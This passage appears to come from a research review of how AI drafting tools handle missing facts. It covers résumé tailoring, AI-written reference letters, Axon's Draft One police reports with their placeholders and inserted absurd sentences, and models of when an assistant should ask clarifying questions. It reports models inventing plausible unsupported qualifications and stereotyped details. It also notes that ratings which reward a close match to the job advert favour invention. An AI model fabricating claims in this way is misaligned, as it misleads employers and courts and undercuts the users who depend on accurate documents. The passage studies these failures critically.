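On its own, the strict prompt reduced detected errors to zero with GPT-4.1-nano at the least random setting. The count for cloud services was a real measurement this time, because the software that restores the original text was switched off. Takano found that a similar prompt left half the drafts affected, but Takano's judge checked for any unsupported statement, while these detectors checked for a few specific kinds. A prompt may well stop a model from changing an employer's name without stopping it from adding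 a plausible responsibility.

Even job titles can be hard to judge automatically. With all the protections on, the detector flagged a change from "Senior Data Analyst" to "Lead Data Analyst", which Indukuri and Agrawal regard as a likely false alarm. In many companies, though, a lead supervises other people and a senior analyst doesn't, so an interviewer could reasonably ask how large the applicant's team was.

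Both studies used synthetic résumés and adverts that listed requirements the applicant didn't meet. Real applicants usually choose jobs that suit them better, so a model would have fewer missing qualifications to invent. But real résumés are messier and less complete, which could leave more gaps for a model to fill.

### Why invention can earn a higher score

Takano's judge also rated each draft from 1 to 5 for its fit to the job, without considering whether the draft was true. The ordinary prompt scored 4.88 and the prompt that forbade additions scored 4.55. The honest drafts scored lower because they described an applicant who didn't meet all the requirements. For example, if the advert asks for a certificate, a résumé that claims one fits better than a résumé that doesn't, even if the claim is false.

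If a model is trained on ratings of usefulness that reward a match with the advert and ignore the original résumé, training will favour claiming whatever the advert asks for. One remedy is to give the raters the claim sheet and deduct points for every unsupported claim. The gap of 0.33 points is uncertain, because nearly all the ratings were close to 5 and Takano didn't compare them with human ratings, but its direction is easy to explain.

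Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) built *RESUMEFLOW*, a résumé tool that told the model to be truthful and gave the user two scores, one for how well the new résumé matched the job and one for how much of the original it preserved. They warned that a high match with low preservation could mean that the model had invented large parts of the résumé.

The idea is sensible, but the simpler version of their preservation score can miss additions completely. It divides the number of distinct words the two résumés share by the number of distinct words in whichever résumé has fewer. Suppose the original has 200 distinct words, and the new version keeps them all and adds 40 more. The score is 200/200, or a perfect 1, even if the 40 new words describe a job the applicant never had. A second version, which compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning, may do better. Takano's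 results show the same problem in practice, since the ordinary prompt kept nearly all the real claims but added almost seven unsupported ones.

Models that screen job applications also seem to favour a close match to the job advert. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write 5,500 cover letters from real CVs and nine models score them. When the scoring models were given only the letter, its similarity to the advert had nearly three times the weight of the next most important feature, readability. An assistant can increase that similarity honestly by choosing the applicant's most relevant experience, but inventing relevant experience would also increase it. Pagan and colleagues didn't check which letters were accurate.

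Scores changed when the scoring models were also given the CV. Similarity to the CV then counted as much as similarity to the advert. GPT-4o-mini, whose letters had followed the adverts most closely, went from one of the highest-rated writers to slightly below average. This suggests that a rater who has the original document will judge a draft differently from one who has only the draft. It doesn't show that the scoring models detected any inventions, because differences between writers shrank overall once the CV was available.

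### Real applicants and recommendation letters

Studies of real applications have measured ratings, editing and hiring, but not how often the drafts were accurate. They still help show what might happen to an invented detail outside an experiment.

In a small study, *Can ChatGPT Fool the Match?* (2024), Chen, Tao and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write personal statements for a training post in plastic surgery. The prompt described the applicant as a final-year medical student in Canada and gave almost no other facts. They asked for "specific and compelling stories" and the applicant's proudest accomplishments, and ended the prompt with "Please do not use placeholders," so ChatGPT had to make up any story it included.

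Two retired members of the selection committee scored eleven of these statements alongside eleven by real trainees. The invented statements averaged 7.45 out of 10 and the real ones 7.70, a difference too small to rule out chance. The surgeons were right about two-thirds of the time when judging whether a trainee or a model had written a statement, compared with the half expected from guessing. With so few statements, the study could have missed a modest difference in quality, but it shows that experienced readers can give high marks to a personal statement based on almost no facts about the applicant.

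Recommendation letters are harder still, because they depend on what the writer has seen the applicant do. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT the qualifications that seven real applicants to a medical training programme had highlighted in their personal statements. Eight faculty members rated the AI letters and two human letters for each applicant, without knowing that AI had written any of them. The AI letters averaged 4.14 out of 5, and the human letters averaged 3.29.

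The scores by applicant strength are more worrying than the average. Human letters scored 3.63 for the stronger applicants and 2.85 for the weaker ones, while AI letters scored 4.13 and 4.17. The reviewers rated the letters, not the applicants, but a selection committee would learn less from letters that all sound equally enthusiastic. Snedegar and colleagues acknowledge that AI may inflate the qualifications of weaker candidates, but they didn't check the letters for accuracy. ChatGPT had no record of how any of these applicants behaved with patients, so any letter that described this went beyond the information it had.

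In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), Wan, Pu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Alpaca, another early model, to write reference letters from short biographies. They used a third model to find sentences the biographies didn't support, and compared the letters for men and women. ChatGPT's unsupported sentences about men were more positive than its full letters about men. Its unsupported sentences about women were less likely than its full letters about women to describe someone who leads or takes the initiative. In one example, a woman was "a joy to work with", while a man with the same biography had "natural comedic talent".

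These models are now out of date, and Wan and colleagues give no overall rate of invention. Their method would also flag some harmless sentences, such as "I recommend her warmly", which no biography can support. But the result suggests that when a letter needs a personal quality the user hasn't supplied, the model may draw on a stereotype rather than fill the gap at random.

Evidence from the job site Freelancer.com suggests that many applicants would not correct these details before sending them. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used data from 2023 to study a tool that wrote cover letters with one click. They concluded from the time between the click and the application that workers submitted most of the AI letters with little or no editing. Workers who spent longer editing were more likely to get the job, though they may also have cared more about it. The researchers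 didn't check whether the letters were true, and a quick edit may be enough for a short, accurate letter. But Takano's reviewer missed nearly half of the plausible additions even with a claim sheet to hand, so a worker who sends a letter almost immediately will probably miss more.

Not every false claim on a résumé comes from AI. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) found that about 21% of applicants who completed an interview for a junior programming job had listed at least one required skill that they couldn't demonstrate. An AI system conducted and graded the interviews, and a human expert who checked 60 recordings agreed with 96% of its verdicts on individual skills. The study doesn't report who wrote the résumés. Some applicants may have exaggerated and others may have accepted a line that a model added, and an employer can't tell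 which.

A model can also make the opposite error and leave out a real skill because the résumé doesn't mention it. *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring via Multi-Source Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Provenance Tracking* (Abhinav, 2026) describes a tool that searches an applicant's old résumés before rewriting the current one. For one senior data analyst job, it found early experience with relevant software that the applicant had since dropped from their résumé. The tool's own score for fit to the job rose from 59 to 82 out of 100 without invention. For two jobs in fields where the applicant had no experience, the search found superficially similar material and the score fell by 8 points.

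If the model writes something without a source, the tool keeps it separate from the applicant's job history and leaves it out of the finished résumé. The applicant can still look through these suggestions, some of which may be true. Abhinav saw no invented company names in 18 runs, but this was an informal observation based on one person's career.

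## AI-drafted police reports: blanks the officer must fill

Abhinav's résumé tool leaves unsupported text out of the finished document. Police report software can't always do that, because a prosecutor may need to know what the officer saw and why they made an arrest, even if nobody said it aloud. Draft One, from the American body-camera company Axon, leaves placeholders for the officer to fill. It has been on sale since 2024, so it shows how placeholders work in practice.

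Draft One transcribes only the audio from the officer's body camera, and an OpenAI language model turns the transcript into a first-person report. If an officer smells alcohol on a driver's breath but doesn't mention it on camera, the transcript won't include it. Axon therefore encourages officers to describe what they see as they work and to repeat back what people tell them.

### From recording to signed report

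Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process in detail.

1. The officer stops recording. The camera uploads the audio, and five minutes later the officer can request a draft.
2. The officer chooses one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length.
3. The software suggests details that may be missing from the transcript. The officer can type or dictate them, or skip this step.
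4. The model writes the draft. Where the audio lacks necessary information, it adds a bracketed placeholder marked "INSERT".
5. The officer edits the draft and fills or deletes each placeholder.
6. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and believe it matches their memory.
7. The officer submits the report to a supervisor or, if the department uses another company's records system, copies the text into it.

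The placeholders are for names, legal justifications and other details, according to Criminal Legal News. In a drink-driving case, for example, the draft might contain "I noticed [INSERT: signs of intoxication]."

By default, officers can't use Draft One for felonies or when they have made an arrest, but departments can lift these limits. In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2024) quotes Axon executives as saying that most agencies using the product at the time used it for all incidents.

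### What filling or deleting a blank proves

Unlike an ordinary email program, the software shows an error message if an officer tries to submit a report that still contains a placeholder. This prevents officers from leaving one in by accident. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that an officer can clear the error by deleting the placeholder.

If the officer in the drink-driving case replaces the placeholder with "slurred speech and a strong smell of alcohol", the officer has evidently read that sentence and added information the model had no access to. But the addition may still be false, and the officer may not have read the next paragraph.

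Deleting the placeholder proves much less than filling it in. A click anywhere inside the brackets selects the whole placeholder, so the officer can remove it with one more keystroke. Deleting it may be right, since the driver may have shown no signs of intoxication. But an officer who thought about it and had nothing to add leaves the same finished report as one who was in a hurry. A supervisor might catch a deletion from the middle of a sentence, because it leaves a fragment such as "I noticed", but deleting a placeholder that stands alone leaves no visible gap.

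Departments can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft. Replacing a placeholder with new text counts towards this total but deleting one doesn't, so Axon seems to accept that deletion is poor evidence that an officer has read the draft. Yet deleting or moving other words does count, so an officer with a 400-word draft and a 10% threshold could pass by cutting 40 words without adding anything. Some departments only warn officers who fall short and let them submit anyway.

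The typed name shows that the officer has accepted responsibility for the report, but people often sign things they haven't read. Officers who move their reports into another system can also copy up to half the text, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign. Axon describes the placeholder check only for reports submitted through its own software. For copying, Axon mentions the rule on changes and a check for deliberate errors in its guide, so it is unclear whether a leftover placeholder would stop an officer from copying the text.

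### Deliberate errors as a reading check

Departments can set Draft One to add absurd sentences to each draft. In one of Axon's examples, an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. In another, a game of rock-paper-scissors decides the suspect's fate. The sentences appear only after the officer moves the draft into the report, not in the preview, and the officer must remove them before submitting or copying the text.

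An inserted sentence about squirrels tests whether the officer looked at the rest of the draft, which placeholders can't do. Brackets stand out even to someone who is only scrolling, but a sentence that looks ordinary has to be read, at least quickly. The squirrel sentence is still much easier to catch than the errors that matter, such as a report that a driver admitted to four beers when the driver admitted to two. EFF (2024) quotes a senior prosecutor in King County, Washington, who warned that some AI errors are so small that officers will miss them in review. Takano's résumé reviewer also had difficulty catching plausible additions.

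Realistic errors would be a better test. The software would record where it had put them and could block the report until the officer corrected them. But if the block failed, a false statement would enter a legal record, and Axon's safeguards have failed before. EFF found that Axon had told the police department in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times.

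Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that feedback on even the absurd errors was "not-great" and that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it." He didn't explain why. Departments may have disliked paying for a time-saving tool that makes extra work, or worried that officers would miss an inserted error, such as a squirrel, and that it would end up in court.

### Keeping the first draft

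Noah Spitzer-Williams, who managed the product at Axon, explained in Officer Magazine's *Reporting Live* (2024) that the placeholders cue officers to add information and help with proofreading if an officer tries to submit a report without dealing with them. He also said that Axon had "turned off the creativity" and told the model to stick to the transcript. This is a reasonable design for a report that may be used as evidence, because a model required to produce a complete report might otherwise invent a detail such as the smell of alcohol, and an officer could easily accept it.

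Whether the placeholders work depends on what officers do with them, and until recently outsiders couldn't find out because Draft One didn't save its drafts. Once an officer had copied the text and closed the window, the original was gone, and nothing in the finished report showed which words came from the model. An Axon product manager said this was deliberate, because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers.

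Another Axon executive argued that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a Draft One report, unlike a word-processed one, has two authors. EFF has the better argument, at least on placeholders, because the first draft is the only record of where the placeholders were and what the officer was supposed to fill in.

California has since changed the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill called SB 524 on 10 October 2025, making California the second state after Utah to require police to disclose that AI helped write a report, as Kiowa County Press reports. California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which contains the new rules, goes further than disclosure:

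- The police agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- It must also keep a record of who used AI to create the report and which video or audio they used.
- The report must name the AI program and state prominently that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that the facts are true.

When the bill was before the legislature, EFF argued that Draft One couldn't comply with it. Axon then designed a feature for keeping original drafts, and it links the feature to the new legislation. The feature is off unless a department turns it on. Axon's guide, revised in May 2026, still describes the feature as a planned release for December 2025. The guide also describes a department-wide report on Draft One use, which EFF couldn't find in 2025.

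A department or court that has the original draft can compare it with the finished report to see whether the officer filled each placeholder, deleted it or rewrote the sentence around it. A department could also compare officers and look more closely at any who delete nearly all their placeholders.

Some questions would remain, because officers can add details before the model writes the draft, and Axon records that they did so but not what they typed or dictated. If the draft mentions slurred speech that nobody described on the recording, a defence lawyer can't tell whether the officer supplied it or the model invented it. Axon also leaves the deliberate errors out of the saved draft, so it doesn't show where they were.

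### Whether Draft One saves time

According to Police Magazine, a police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, said when Axon launched Draft One that his agency had cut the time it spent on reports by 82%. KQED reports that the same department took eight minutes per report with the software and 23 without it, a cut of about 65%. Neither result comes from a randomised trial, so officers may have used the software mostly for simple incidents.

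*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, held in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. Across 755 reports, the time from opening a report to submitting it did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The average across all the reports is hard to interpret because some stayed open for a very long time. Among the 732 that took less than four hours, officers without the tool averaged about 51 minutes, and officers with it took about two minutes longer. Allowing for chance, the true effect in this group could plausibly be anything from about six minutes saved to ten minutes added, which is consistent with a small benefit but not with halving the time.

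Adams and colleagues suggest that placeholders may be part of the explanation. Many officers already use templates for common incidents, and filling in an AI draft may be similar. They also note that the narrative is only part of a report. Officers must enter details of every witness and piece of evidence separately, so the trial could have missed a small saving on the narrative.

Reading the draft also takes time. The police department in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial, and its deputy chief said that reviewing drafts had reduced the time officers saved, according to EFF. He added that officers had to fill in anything they saw but hadn't said aloud, as Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* reports. Manchester also stopped using the product in 2024, according to Techdirt.

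Other departments are happier with it. The assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, says it saves hours and makes reports more accurate because officers now describe what they see (Daily Press, *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports*, 2026). The Manchester trial, now more than two years old, used an earlier OpenAI model and a version of Draft One without the current suggestions for missing details, so a new trial might find a benefit.

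Evidence on similar tools is mixed. Ian Adams, who led the Manchester trial, summarized studies of other AI tools in a passage quoted by the ACLU. One police tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, while software that writes clinical notes saved doctors about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. None of these figures separates out the time people spent on placeholders.

### Whether the reports are any better

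Adams and other researchers later asked 92 experienced police supervisors to rate 80 reports from a randomised trial, without telling them which ones AI had helped to write. The ACLU reports that 20 of the 80 came from Draft One. The supervisors couldn't tell which ones these were, and rated them about the same overall as the others but less accurate. Adams estimates that using the tool would move a typical report from the 50th percentile for perceived accuracy to the 36th.

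This is modest evidence that the reports were less accurate. The supervisors hadn't been at the scenes, so they could only judge how accurate each report seemed. They also rated several qualities, which makes it more likely that at least one would differ by chance.

The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, which the researchers attribute to the tool's reliance on the transcript. The placeholders and the officers' editing were supposed to make up for this, but apparently didn't fully. The supervisors still approved about 22% of reports whether or not they were AI-assisted, so a second reader may not catch what the officer left out.

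### Gaps that no placeholder marks

A placeholder only helps with a gap the model detects. EFF gives the example of a suspect who keeps saying "yeah" to show that he is listening. The model might report that he agreed with the officer, or even that he confessed. Nothing is obviously missing from what he said, so the model may not leave a blank.

Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) reports a similar error in Heber City, Utah. An officer's camera picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the department's AI software wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. This error was easy to catch, but if the film had been a crime drama, the software might have added a believable threat. Placeholders could even make such errors harder to notice if officers assume that the text outside the brackets is reliable, though none of these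 studies tests that.

A checklist can catch some of the gaps a model would miss. According to the US Justice Department's COPS Office (2025), software from Truleo, a competitor of Axon, asks an officer reporting a domestic incident about any injuries and about children, including their names and birth dates. The type of incident triggers these questions, so the officer gets them even if nobody mentioned a child on the recording. A checklist would also suit the boiler letter, since nearly every letter about repairs needs the date of the first report. It works less well for unusual cases, where nobody has thought to list the crucial detail.

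Even when a placeholder is in the right place, the user still has to supply the missing fact. Police in Oklahoma City compared their own reports with AI drafts before adopting Draft One, and a detective there told the COPS Office that officers had to fill in missing information about half the time. Leaving this to the officer is reasonable for a police report, because the model has already written up a long conversation. Placeholders are much less useful when the missing details are most of what the user wants, which is why OpenAI rejects the generic Valentine's card.

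Placeholders also rely on the user's memory, which the draft may distort. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, the participants read an AI-generated report of the incident, which for some contained false details. The false details impaired their memory of what had happened. Actively monitoring the report for errors, or watching body-camera footage, largely reduced the harm. The participants had only read about the incident, so an officer who was there might be harder to mislead, but errors in a draft could still affect what the officer remembers when filling in its blanks.

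Stanley proposes instead that officers record their own account, which software would then transcribe and tidy up. The police would keep the recording, so anyone could compare it with the report. Draft One now lets officers dictate an account and generate a draft without using any footage, but Axon doesn't keep the dictation.

Axon's newer suggestions also come before the draft. The software analyses the transcript and lists details the officer may want to add. Axon tells officers that answering at this stage will save them revisions. An officer who mentions the smell of alcohol here shouldn't need a placeholder for it in the draft. Officers can ignore any suggestions that seem irrelevant, or skip them all.

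## Asking before writing: effects on users and when a question is worth its cost

Draft One shows the officer suggestions for missing details before the model writes anything. A chatbot can likewise ask the user a few questions before it starts any document. Answering takes time, so the questions are worthwhile only if they improve the document enough to justify that time.

*Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024) describes two experiments testing whether asking users questions before writing improves the result. Participants described a short document they wanted, such as a letter, a memo or a one-page report, and a language model asked them three questions about it. The model then wrote one version using their answers and another using only the original request, and the participants judged both.

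### Do people prefer documents written after questions?

The first experiment was a pilot with eight people in January 2024, using GPT-3.5. They rated each document from 1 to 5, and across 14 pairs the version based on their answers scored almost the same as the other version. This was partly due to the rating scale, because people saw the documents one at a time. Several who saw the version based on their answers second said they would have rated the other one lower if they had seen it second.

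Their comments were more useful than their ratings. They saw little point in simple factual questions, such as the name of their organisation, because the version written without their answers often had a placeholder they could fill in afterwards. They preferred questions that raised something they hadn't thought of. Some also complained that the version based on their answers just repeated their own words, while the other contained new ideas, a few of which were false.

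In the second experiment, Tix told the model to ask more insightful questions and to add "creative original insights" to the version based on the answers. Asking for originality makes sense for a poem or a proposal but is risky for a letter that depends on facts, because the model may invent some. Tix didn't count unsupported claims in either version.

This time 65 people, recruited through social media and two university classes, requested 71 documents. The system picked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini Pro at random for each document and showed the two versions side by side. People could then revise either version with up to three further instructions, which they did for 36 of the documents.

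| Judgement | Version written after questions | Version without questions | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 41 | 25 | 5 |
| More useful as it stood | 40 | 22 | 9 |
| Better overall, after revision | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| More useful, after revision | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Tix reports the preference before revision as statistically significant. But if people had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 41 to 25 in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time. Also, only one of the two versions came from a prompt that asked for original insights, so the answers may not account for the whole difference.

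Revision narrowed the gap. Tix suggests one reason is that everyone had already read the questions and could type the same information into their instructions for the other version. Questions may therefore help people work out what they want to say, even if they say it later.

The requests ranged from a letter divorcing a cat to an email making peace with a friend after twenty years. Tix breaks the results down by model and by user but not by type of document, so we can't tell which documents gained most. GPT-4 Turbo benefited most from the answers, and was the only model whose users still clearly preferred the version based on them after revision. All three models are now obsolete, so this ranking is mainly of historical interest. People who used AI less often seemed to favour the questions more, though the groups were small.

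A few comments suggest that asking questions kept the assistant from inventing some details. One person objected that the version written without questions had turned their event into a costume party, and another that theirs had added a weather-forecasting project they hadn't mentioned.

Most participants didn't mind being asked. Of the 65, 39 disagreed that the questions were annoying, and 55 said they would answer questions from an AI if it led to better results. But they had volunteered for a study of AI, and some had made up a document for it. People who urgently need a real document may be less patient.

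### Multiple-choice questions about an email

Answering takes less effort if the user can pick from a list. Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, tested a tool called ResQ, which finds each point in an incoming email that needs a reply and turns it into a multiple-choice question. For example, if a manager asks an employee to look after the company's fixed assets, ResQ might ask the employee whether they accept the role and whether they can do the annual inventory check. The employee clicks the answers or adds their own, and GPT-4o writes the reply.

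Twelve people in Japan each replied to 18 emails, six by answering ResQ's questions, six by typing instructions to a model and six without AI. They worked faster with ResQ and found it less demanding than either alternative. But Miura and colleagues measured speed in characters of finished email per second, so a longer reply written in the same time counts as faster work. Other people rated the replies written with ResQ higher than those written without AI, but about the same as those written from typed instructions. Compared with typing instructions, answering questions therefore made the work easier for the writer but made little difference to the reader.

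The participants also felt less in control of their replies and less as if they had written them. In a second study, eight people used ResQ for their own email for five days, and three of them reported the same feelings. One of the three, a student, couldn't remember something she had discussed with her professor by email when the professor later asked her about it. Someone who pays this little attention to a reply may also miss a detail that the model invented.

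ResQ could find the missing facts by reading the incoming email, which listed what the sender wanted to know. An assistant writing the boiler letter would have no such list. In the experiment, Miura and colleagues also gave people the information they needed, such as a schedule. A tenant might have to scroll through weeks of calls to find the right date, so the question would take more effort to answer.

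### People check less after answering questions

Questions can also make people less careful with the result. The best evidence comes from everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or earbuds, rather than from drafting. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three recommendations each, two of which broke a requirement shown on the screen. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the recommended one would take two. Before each recommendation, half the participants answered two questions about their preferences.

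| | Answered questions first | No questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 52% | 39% |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 76% | 61% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 55 seconds | 81 seconds |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. They were also more likely to accept a flawed recommendation when the mistake was about something they had answered a question on (60%) than when it was about something else (43%). If the same happens with letters, a tenant who has just told the assistant when they phoned the landlord may miss an invented detail about that call, such as a promise to send a plumber.

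It isn't clear whether the questions themselves made people less careful. The answers also shaped the recommendations, so people may have been less careful because the advice suited them better. Nobody had to use the lock or live in the flat either, and people may check more thoroughly when the choice will affect them.

### The value of a question

These costs and benefits can be compared directly. The value of a question is the expected quality of the best draft the assistant could write after getting the answer, minus the expected quality of the best draft it could write now:

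*value of a question = expected quality of the best draft after the answer − expected quality of the best draft now*

"Expected" means averaged over all possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. Asking is worthwhile when the expected value exceeds the burden of answering. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask for clarification, traces this idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. OpenAI's Model Spec describes a similar trade-off without numbers.

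The options for the boiler letter can be compared in minutes of the tenant's time, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose a guessed date is wrong 70% of the time, and the tenant then spends 20 minutes explaining and rewriting. A placeholder takes half a minute to fill in, but 5% of the time the tenant overlooks it and sends a letter with "[date]" in it, which also takes 20 minutes to fix. Answering a question takes one minute. For comparison, suppose a default tone is wrong 20% of the time and takes two minutes to fix.

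| What the assistant does | Calculation | Expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses the date | 0.7 × 20 | 14 |
| Leaves a placeholder for the date | 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 | 1.5 |
| Asks for the date and gets an immediate answer | 1 | 1 |
| Asks for the date, but waiting for the reply costs 10 minutes | 1 + 10 | 11 |
| Uses a default tone | 0.2 × 2 | 0.4 |
| Asks about the tone | 1 | 1 |

The assistant should therefore ask for the date but not about the tone. The best draft it can write without asking has a placeholder for the date. Compared with that draft, asking saves the tenant 1.5 minutes, and answering takes one minute, so the tenant gains half a minute. Compared with a draft that guesses the date, asking would save 14 minutes. An experiment that compares asking only with guessing will make questions look much more valuable than they are.

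The result also depends on how quickly the tenant replies. If the tenant types the request, goes to make dinner and comes back to a question instead of a letter, they might lose ten minutes. In that case, using a placeholder is much better than asking, although asking is still better than guessing.

Small changes in the other numbers can also change which option is best. When the tenant answers immediately, asking is better than leaving a placeholder only if they would overlook more than 2.5% of placeholders. Software that refused to send a letter with a placeholder in it, much as Draft One blocks unfinished reports, could reduce the time lost to a placeholder to about half a minute, and then asking first would no longer save time. Guessing is better than asking only if the guess is wrong less than 5% of the time, which could be true if the tenant had typed "I told him the day it broke, last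 Sunday", but not if they had given no hint.

Leaving the date out of the letter takes none of the tenant's time at first, but a vaguer letter might lead to more correspondence. If the vaguer letter has more than a one in twenty chance of causing 20 minutes of extra work, asking for the date is better.

The assistant can also leave a placeholder and ask about it in a note above the letter. The tenant doesn't have to wait, and the note makes the placeholder harder to miss. If the note cut the share of overlooked placeholders from 5% to 1%, the expected time lost would be 0.5 + 0.01 × 20, or 0.7 minutes, which is less than if the assistant asked first.

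The same reasoning explains why Tix's participants disliked factual questions. Typing an organisation's name takes as long before the draft as after it, and nothing else in the document depends on the name. A question is much more useful when the answer would change the surrounding text. If someone is writing to an estranged friend after twenty years, the reason they fell out affects nearly every sentence, so a placeholder for it wouldn't work. The date in the boiler letter has little effect on the rest of the text, so asking for it is only slightly better than leaving a placeholder.

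Reduced checking adds to the expected time lost by asking. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of another 20-minute mistake in the letter, and that answering a question makes the tenant 13 percentage points less likely to catch it, the gap Zheng and colleagues found for flawed recommendations. This adds 0.1 × 0.13 × 20 minutes, or about a quarter of a minute. Asking for the date is then still better than leaving a placeholder, but only by about 15 seconds.

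Real assistants have to estimate these numbers, and some evidence from outside drafting suggests that they can do so reasonably well. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had agents weigh the expected gain from each question against the effort of answering it. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Agents also respond to being told how busy the user is. In *LHAW*'s tests, each question improved the result more when the prompt made the user's time seem more valuable. When the prompt described a supervisor who was easier to reach, agents got further with their tasks but gained less from each question.

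### When one answer reveals others

A single answer can sometimes fill several gaps. Someone who wants an email to start without a greeting probably also wants it short and direct. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how many questions an assistant should ask when preferences are correlated like this.

Their model treats each user as a list of *n* yes-or-no preferences. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each preference has a small chance, *p*, of departing from the group's pattern. The assistant knows how large the groups are and how often people depart from the pattern, but not which group a user belongs to. It can't ask about the group directly, partly because people may not know or may not want to say. Instead, it asks about *k* individual preferences and guesses the rest. If *B* of the guesses are wrong,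 the user's score is

*U = n − k − B*

so answering a question costs as much as one wrong guess.

If the groups are equally large and people rarely depart from their group's pattern, asking one question is often best, because the answer probably reveals the user's group and so most of their other preferences. If people depart from the pattern about half the time, every preference is nearly a coin toss and the assistant shouldn't ask anything. Asking nothing may also be best if one group is much larger than the other, since guessing what most people like is usually right.

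This last result is good for the average user but bad for unusual ones. Suppose there are ten preferences, nine users in ten belong to the larger group, and each preference departs from the pattern one time in ten. The formula gives these scores:

| | User in the larger group | User in the smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question; the assistant guesses what the larger group likes | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
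| One question; the assistant guesses that the rest match the answer | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The paper's main result is that guesses drift towards the typical user and that questions can correct this. An assistant that maximises the average score will ask nothing and get almost everything wrong for one user in ten. Asking one question would remove the gap between these users and the rest, but lower the average score by 0.8 points.

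How many questions are worth asking therefore depends on how much one cares about inequality. Park and colleagues represent this with a number, γ, in a standard formula for social welfare:

*W = E[sum over users of U^(1−γ)] ÷ (1−γ)*

When γ is 0, only the total score matters, and as γ rises, low scores matter more. In the model, the best number of questions can rise with γ at first, but it eventually falls back to zero. This is because a user whose remaining preferences are all guessed wrong scores 0 however many questions they answered, and that is more likely when fewer guesses are left. The result depends on questions being so burdensome that a user who answered all of them would also score 0.

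### A test with sushi rankings

Park and colleagues tested the idea on a real dataset in which 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A program looked up whether a person liked certain kinds, starting with the most informative, and guessed the rest from what other people with the same answers liked. This time each question counted as only 0.3 of a wrong guess.

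The best number of questions was four with γ at 0, nine with γ at 5, and all ten with γ at 10. The number didn't fall again because each question took less off the score, so even someone who answered all ten still scored 7.

The test confirms that giving more weight to inequality can justify asking more questions, but it is a simulation with fixed rankings. No real person answered the ten questions about sushi, and no language model wrote anything. Real people might get bored after a few questions or answer carelessly. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that their model unrealistically treats answering as equally burdensome for every user. In the boiler example, a tenant who reads English slowly might need three minutes to answer a question but overlook one placeholder in five. The placeholder would then take at least 4 minutes of the tenant's time on average, so asking would be better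 by a wider margin than for the average tenant.

### Can an assistant infer facts in the same way?

The argument works less well for facts. Some facts are correlated. For example, a tenant who mentions a baby probably needs heating more urgently, and people notice most boiler faults in cold weather. But a rough guess, which is enough for a taste, is not enough for a date. Knowing that the tenant probably called on a weekday in winter improves the assistant's guess but still leaves dozens of possible dates.

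An answer about one fact therefore tends to settle only that fact. If the boiler letter needs the date of the first report, the name of the person who took the call and the tenant's reference number, asking about one reveals almost nothing about the other two. This would be a reason not to ask in the model, where a question is as bad as a mistake. But in the boiler example a wrong date is twenty times as bad as a question, so asking can be worthwhile even if the answer reveals nothing else.

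The model also leaves out the assistant's options of using a placeholder for a missing fact or writing around it. In the model, the assistant has to guess every preference it doesn't ask about. That is reasonable for tone, because an email can't leave its tone blank. But when a fact is missing, the alternative to asking more questions is usually a placeholder rather than a guess about what is typical.

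The warning about unusual users still applies whenever an assistant guesses. It may write a résumé as if the applicant had worked without a break, or a letter to a school as if the child lived with both parents. These guesses are right for many people, so they may look harmless in an average score. The mistakes mostly affect people who took years off to care for a relative or who are raising a child alone, and these people have to correct the draft each time.

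## How preference ratings discourage questions, and ways to correct them

An assistant can choose between asking and guessing only if it notices that something is missing. Models often notice when asked to look, but they rarely act on it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 short factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?", where the answer depends on the year. The study tested question answering rather than drafting with missing facts, but the habit of answering anyway could easily carry over to letters.

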